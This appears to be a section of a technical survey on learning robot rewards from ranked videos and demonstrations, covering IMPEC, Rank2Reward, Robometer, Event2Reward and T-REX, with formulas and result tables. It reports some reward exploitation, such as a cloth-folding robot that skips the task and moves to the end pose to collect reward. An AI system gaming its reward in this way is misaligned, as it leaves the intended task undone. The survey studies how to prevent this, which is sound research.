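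IMPEC keeps a ranked list of recordings and a reward network that estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. It selects the unranked recording whose place in the list would reduce that uncertainty most. A judge then compares this recording with a few others until its place is clear. Each placement labels the new recording against every recording already in the list, since a recording that beats number 5 also beats everything below it. For 12 recordings, this takes at most 33 comparisons and labels all 66 pairs.

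The table shows average true returns over five runs. The middle column gives the results for a method that also picks informative comparisons but treats each pair separately.

| Task | Standard preference learning | Informative pairs | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 7.33 | 18.13 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 5.34 | 11.78 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 13.33 | 17.65 |
| Lava, goal moves in the test | 3.51 | 3.60 | 7.21 |
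| Fetch the key | 10.60 | 9.93 | 11.52 |
| Go to the door | 1.58 | 1.55 | 1.67 |

The averages mostly reflect how often a run learned the wrong goal. In the lava task, the standard method's results had a standard deviation of 12.83, compared with 1.97 for IMPEC, because some of the standard method's runs succeeded and others failed badly. Because there were only five runs per task, Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. IMPEC made little difference in the last two tasks, and no method learned to find the right door.

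Like T-REX, IMPEC can use only existing recordings. If every agent in the data stops only at the goal, no choice of comparisons can distinguish reaching the goal from calming the water. This is less of a problem in the task with moving obstacles, because obstacles sometimes force the agent to stop elsewhere. IMPEC is also sensitive to the judge's mistakes, because one wrong answer can put a recording in the wrong part of the list and produce many wrong labels. The experiments used fairly reliable answers.

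Two newer methods address the problem differently. Pan and colleagues proposed in 2026 to update the reward continually, which should make an exploit less appealing the longer the agent uses it. In GRACE, the reward is written as a program, so the error behind the spoon's path could be as easy to see as a missing absolute value, and a person could correct it before a robot used the reward.

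## Ranking videos to reward robots across many tasks

T-REX and D-REX learn a separate reward for each task. A network trained on ranked games of Breakout can't score a game of Pong, so each of the eight Atari games needed its own recordings, ranking and network. D-REX produces its rankings automatically, but it still has to clone a demonstrator and run the clone with added noise for every new task. A household robot might have to open microwaves, fold towels and wipe counters in kitchens that all look different, and few people would record and rank a dozen attempts at each job. Later researchers have therefore looked for ways to rank videos without a judge and to train a single reward network for many tasks.

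### Ordering the frames of one video

In a video of someone opening a drawer, later frames usually show the drawer further open. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) uses this order instead of a ranking of whole attempts. The method draws two frames from the same successful video, labels the later one as better, and trains a network $\hat u$ with the same loss as T-REX, treating each frame as a snippet. Burke and colleagues had already compared moments within ultrasound scans in this way. A video of 100 frames gives 4,950 labeled pairs, and the method needs neither a judge nor the demonstrator's actions.

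The network learns how far the task has advanced, which is closer to the value $V(s)$ of a state than to the reward earned in it. Yang and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are optimal and that the true reward is positive in every state, and conclude that the value keeps rising along the video. Positive rewards alone don't imply that, because without discounting, the remaining return shrinks as the agent collects its reward. In practice, the method relies on a competent person bringing the task closer to completion at nearly every step.

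The videos contain only good behavior, so nothing constrains $\hat u$ in other states. In a small maze with 20 demonstrations, the network gave high values to places that no demonstrator had visited, and moving toward higher values didn't always lead to the goal. Yang and colleagues therefore added a classifier $D(s)$, which estimates the probability that a frame comes from the demonstrations and not from the agent. The reward is

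$$\hat r(s)=\ln\sigma(\hat u(s))+\alpha\ln\frac{D(s)}{1-D(s)}.$$

Suppose $\alpha=1$. A frame with a progress score $\sigma(\hat u)$ of 0.90 that the classifier can't tell from a demonstration ($D=0.5$) gets a reward of about −0.11. A strange frame with a progress score of 0.95 but $D=0.05$ gets about −3.0. The classifier keeps training on the agent's behavior, so the agent can't exploit a strange state for long.

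As in GAIL, the classifier also pulls the agent toward the demonstrations, which limits how far the agent can improve on them. Yang and colleagues can accept this limit because their demonstrators are experts. On a real robot arm, Rank2Reward learned six tasks, including opening a drawer and sweeping objects off a table, each in under two hours. GAIL, which is similar but lacks the progress term, reliably learned only reaching and pushing, and in the sweeping task it left 60% of the objects on the table. In eight simulated tasks, Rank2Reward clearly beat the other methods in four and fell behind the best of them in two.

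Each of these rewards covers only one task. Yang and colleagues took a first step toward covering many tasks by training the network on 20,000 clips of everyday activities, with the last frame of each clip as an extra input that indicates the goal. On four randomly chosen new clips, the reward generally rose with the correct goal but did not rise consistently with a wrong one. They did not train a robot on this reward.

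### Pauses, interruptions and missed handles

Many methods use time as the target and set a frame's value to minus the number of frames left in the video. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, criticize this for first-person videos of housework, because people hesitate, do two things at once, or break off to do something else. Suppose someone opens a microwave in 50 frames, but in another video the same person stops halfway for 300 frames to answer the phone. The first frame is worth −50 in one video and −350 in the other, although it shows the same situation.

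Ranking frames by their order is less sensitive to a pause, because the first frame still ranks below the last however long the pause lasts. But it also ranks each frame during the pause above all earlier frames. If the person drops something and picks it up again, the frames just after the drop are wrongly ranked above those just before it.

Verghese and Atkeson also object that such videos rarely show failures, so a model may reward a robot that makes the right movements without completing the task. They tested this with Value Implicit Pretraining (VIP), an earlier model that learns from the time left to the goal. When a robot missed the handle of a microwave and pulled back, VIP still gave it some reward. In one run of a cloth-folding task, the robot learned to skip the first corner, move its gripper to where a successful fold ends, and stop.

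Their alternative rewards the movement of objects. A network trained on human videos predicts how points on the relevant objects will move by the next frame. The closer the observed motion is to the predicted direction, the higher the reward. A robot trying to open a microwave gets no reward if the door doesn't move.

| Task | Starting policy | VIP | Motion reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
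| Fold a cloth | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe a counter | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

The table shows success rates after 100 practice attempts on a real robot. Training with VIP lowered the robot's success rate below that of its starting policy in all three tasks. The comparison somewhat favors the motion reward, since Verghese and Atkeson train a separate motion model for each task, whereas VIP is a general model that takes an image of the goal. Their network also takes the fraction of the attempt that has passed as an input, so it doesn't entirely avoid using time.

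### One reward model for a million recordings

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one reward model for many tasks and robots. Its dataset has 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. The total includes some recordings several times. For example, one source contributes 216,911 trajectories from 34,098 long recordings, because the shorter steps within them also count as trajectories. About 140,000 trajectories, or 13%, come from sources chosen because they include failures, and almost three quarters of those were made in simulators.

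Robometer starts from a *vision-language model*, a network already trained on large amounts of text and images. The model takes a written instruction and either one or two videos, and it has three outputs with a loss for each:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{progress}}+\mathcal L_{\text{success}}+\mathcal L_{\text{preference}}.$$

For each frame of the first video, the progress output gives a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the reward. In a successful demonstration of $T$ frames, the target for frame $t$ is $t/T$, so halfway through the video it is 0.5. The success output estimates whether the task is complete at each frame. The preference output estimates which of the two videos shows the instruction being carried out better.

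Liang and colleagues have no progress targets for most failed attempts, because they don't know how much progress a robot has made when it drops a cup halfway. They train on these attempts through the preference loss, which they also use for recordings with unreliable timing. Operators often leave the camera running after the task is done, so the researchers watched ten recordings from each source and estimated when the task usually ends. If the timing varied too much within a source, they used that source only for comparisons.

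The comparisons come from three sources:

- A successful attempt beats a failed attempt at the same task, and an attempt that a person scored as 70% complete beats one scored at 40%.
- A video that matches the instruction beats one of a different task. If the instruction is to pick up a banana, a perfectly folded towel loses, and its progress target is 0 in every frame.
- A video that runs forward beats an edited version that runs backward for part of its length, so that a robot seems to undo its own work. The progress targets fall during the reversed part.

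Nobody has to compare videos by hand, but the comparisons between attempts depend on success labels that people or programs supplied earlier. In one source, the program's labels were so unreliable that Liang and colleagues filtered out 45% of the recordings.

Both videos in a comparison have eight frames, spaced evenly over the selected part of each recording. If failed attempts tended to run until a time limit, a network given the full recordings could identify them by length alone. The equal-length snippets in T-REX prevent the same shortcut. But eight frames can miss a brief collision in a long attempt, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model may not retain important earlier events in long tasks.

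### What the comparisons add

To learn which parts of the training matter, Liang and colleagues tested several versions of the model on recordings from scenes that were not in any version's training data. *Time correlation* measures how closely predicted progress follows time in successful videos. *Rank correlation* is the share of pairs of attempts ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order, so guessing would score 0 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The last column gives the average difference in final reward between successes and failures.

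| Training | Time correlation | Rank correlation | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| With comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With comparisons and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| The same, without the pretrained vision-language model | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The time correlation is almost the same in the first three rows, while the rank correlation doubles. A model can therefore follow the progress of successful videos very well and still be poor at recognizing failures. If there are no ties, a rank correlation of 0.64 means that 82% of the pairs are in the right order. On LIBERO-90, a set of simulated tasks, the rank correlation similarly rose from 0.63 to 0.74 with comparisons and to 0.92 with failed attempts.

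The best earlier model, RoboReward-4B, had a rank correlation of 0.50. Robometer reached 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on the same data as RoboReward, so most of its lead comes from the larger dataset. They also tested removing one source of comparisons at a time. Removing the reversed videos lowered the rank correlation most, from 0.64 to 0.48. The correlation fell to 0.56 without the comparisons between different tasks and to 0.59 without those between better and worse attempts.

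Robometer's preference output examines both videos together and does not use the Bradley-Terry formula. T-REX computes a separate total for each snippet and compares the totals. When Liang and colleagues tried the Bradley-Terry loss with a separate score for each video, the rank correlation was only 0.33. A drawback of Robometer's design is that comparisons affect the reward only through the parts of the network that the preference and progress outputs share, whereas in T-REX the ranking directly changes the reward of every frame.

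Robometer's reward also worked on real robots. Liang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to steer $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy, to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. Success rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes with Robometer's reward and to 55% with RoboReward's. Each figure comes from 20 trials, and two equally good policies would show a gap this large by chance about 8% of the time. The evidence for Robometer's advantage is stronger on a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then covering the pot. Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%. RoboReward often gave the highest reward for moving the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and reinforced the mistake.

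### Real failures and artificial ones

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that good reward models for robots need much more data on bad behavior. Researchers who train robots by imitation usually discard failed attempts, and dangerous ones are costly to collect. To show the effect of this shortage, they compared three earlier reward models with people's judgments of real robot videos. On simple pick-and-place tasks, the models ranked 72% to 77% of video pairs in the same order as the human judges. On tasks with tools, the models agreed with the judges on only 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing.

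The mistakes resemble those of the microwave robot. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and sets it on the table but knocks it into a bowl, despite an instruction not to. In another, it pours some of the nuts beside the plate. The predicted rewards kept rising during both mistakes. When Tian and colleagues added videos of real failures to one model's prompt, its rankings agreed better with people's.

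T-REX had this kind of data from the start because a ranking has to include worse attempts. On Hopper, an agent trained with only the nine worst demonstrations outperformed all nine. Those demonstrations came from a policy that was still learning, so they showed real mistakes and their consequences. A reward network trained mostly on successes has to extrapolate to failures from few examples.

Tian and colleagues doubt that altered successes can replace real failures, and this objection applies partly to D-REX, because random actions don't produce every mistake a robot would make by itself. But the noisy clone has to react to the situations it gets into, unlike a reversed video. In a reversed video, a cup moves back to the table along the path it came by, while a cup that slips from a gripper falls and may roll away. Liang and colleagues made some of their simulated failures by replaying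 successful demonstrations with random changes to each action, which resembles D-REX.

In the Robometer tests, removing the reversed videos did more harm than removing the comparisons with real and simulated bad attempts, which complicates the argument. This may be partly because the researchers can reverse any successful recording, whereas most sources have no failures to compare. No test gave the model equal amounts of artificial and real failures, though that would settle the question better. Even having many bad attempts doesn't guarantee a good reward, as Tien and colleagues showed when they found reward misidentification.

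### When the ranking is right but the reward doesn't help

Comparing whole attempts shows which one went better but not when something went wrong. A robot may drop a cup, pick it up again and succeed, or it may do almost everything right and fail at the end. In *Event2Reward*, Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026) therefore label events within an attempt. They started with about 100,000 recordings of real robots and kept 72,592, including 46,958 failures. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the events, and people labeled them again without seeing the model's answers. For the 8,146 recordings from one source, the model and the people agreed on the main type of event 87.6% of the time, and reviewers examined the disagreements.

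The events are stalls, setbacks from which the robot recovers, setbacks from which it doesn't, and points after which it makes no further progress. Nobody has to decide what percentage of the task is complete. If a robot drops a cup and picks it up again, the annotation states only that progress was lower in between. Let $\bar p_a$ be the model's progress estimate before the drop, $\bar p_r$ its estimate after the recovery and $p_t$ its estimate for a frame in between. The loss is

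$$\ell(t)=\max\big(0,\;p_t-\min(\bar p_a,\bar p_r)+m\big)^2,$$

where the margin $m$ is normally 0.1. If the estimates before and after are 0.60 and 0.55, an estimate of 0.58 for the cup on the table gives a loss of $0.13^2\approx0.017$. An estimate of 0.40 gives no loss. The T-REX loss, by contrast, keeps rewarding a larger difference even after the order is correct. Event2Reward fixes the scale with time labels from successful attempts that have no such events. Without them, the estimates varied by only 0.002 on average within an attempt, too little to guide a robot.

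During reinforcement learning, the agent receives the change in estimated progress on top of a signal for completing the task:

$$r_t=r_t^{\text{task}}+\gamma p_{t+1}-p_t.$$

The agent loses about as much reward by dropping the cup as it gains by picking it up again, so it can't accumulate reward by repeating the two. This is a form of potential shaping, which in theory leaves the best policy unchanged if progress depends only on the state. Errors in the progress estimate should then slow learning without changing the agent's goal. T-REX lacks this protection because its agent trains only on the learned reward, but it doesn't need a success signal.

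| Tasks | Success signal only | With Robometer | With Event2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 36.8% | 34.0% | 46.9% |
| LIBERO-Object | 47.4% | 60.6% | 72.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 66.4% | 56.4% | 76.3% |
| LIBERO-10 | 26.8% | 40.9% | 54.6% |
| Real robots, inserting parts | 23.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% |
| Real robots, other tasks | 66.7% | 81.7% | 90.0% |

In these tests, Nie and colleagues first adapted Robometer to each set, but its reward was still worse than the success signal alone in two of the four simulated sets. Event2Reward did best throughout. It also uses a newer vision-language model, so the table alone doesn't show that the event labels made the difference.

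Nie and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment to isolate the effect of the labels. They trained several versions of the same model, starting with time labels from successful attempts. They added comparisons between whole successful and failed attempts to one version and the event labels to another, using the same 2,559 extra recordings for both. They then trained robots in four simulated tasks. The success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 19.6% with time labels alone, 19.4% with the comparisons added and 36.7% with the event labels added.

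The comparisons did not help, even though the model had learned them well. On new recordings, the version trained on comparisons ranked the success above the failure in 95.0% of cases, averaged over ten tasks, and in 98.3% on the four tasks used for reinforcement learning. Nie and colleagues conclude that a model can rank whole attempts accurately without providing a useful reward at each step.

Its judgments also depended on the order of the videos. It was right 99.3% of the time when the successful attempt came second and 92.6% when it came first, and swapping the two videos changed its choice in about 7% of pairs. T-REX can't have this problem, because it scores each snippet separately.

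This experiment tests T-REX only indirectly because, as in Robometer, the ranking came from a separate output that the agent never received as a reward. The T-REX loss does act on the reward of each frame, but it has a similar difficulty with timing because it pushes down every frame of the worse snippet equally, including those in which the robot was doing well. Event labels only partly solve this problem. After a setback that the robot never recovered from, the best version's progress estimate was lower than before the setback in 54.5% of comparisons, against 41.6% with time labels alone.

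### Common ancestors

These systems descend from T-REX less directly than they appear to. Liang and colleagues and Nie and colleagues cite neither T-REX nor D-REX, but both cite the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues. T-REX also took its method of learning rewards from comparisons from that work. Yang and colleagues build on Christiano and colleagues too, and credit the idea of ordering frames to earlier research on recognizing human actions in video. The reversed videos come from ReWiND, a 2025 robot reward model. Bayesian REX, TROFI and D-REX descend from T-REX much more directly, since each fits its reward with the T-REX loss or a close variant.

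Like T-REX, the newer models learn from finished recordings without actions, and Robometer and Event2Reward also learn from bad attempts. But the newer models score progress, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the robot has done what the instruction asks. This suits a task like putting a bowl on a table. A T-REX reward has no such end point, so it can keep rising as a Breakout player clears more bricks than any demonstrator did.
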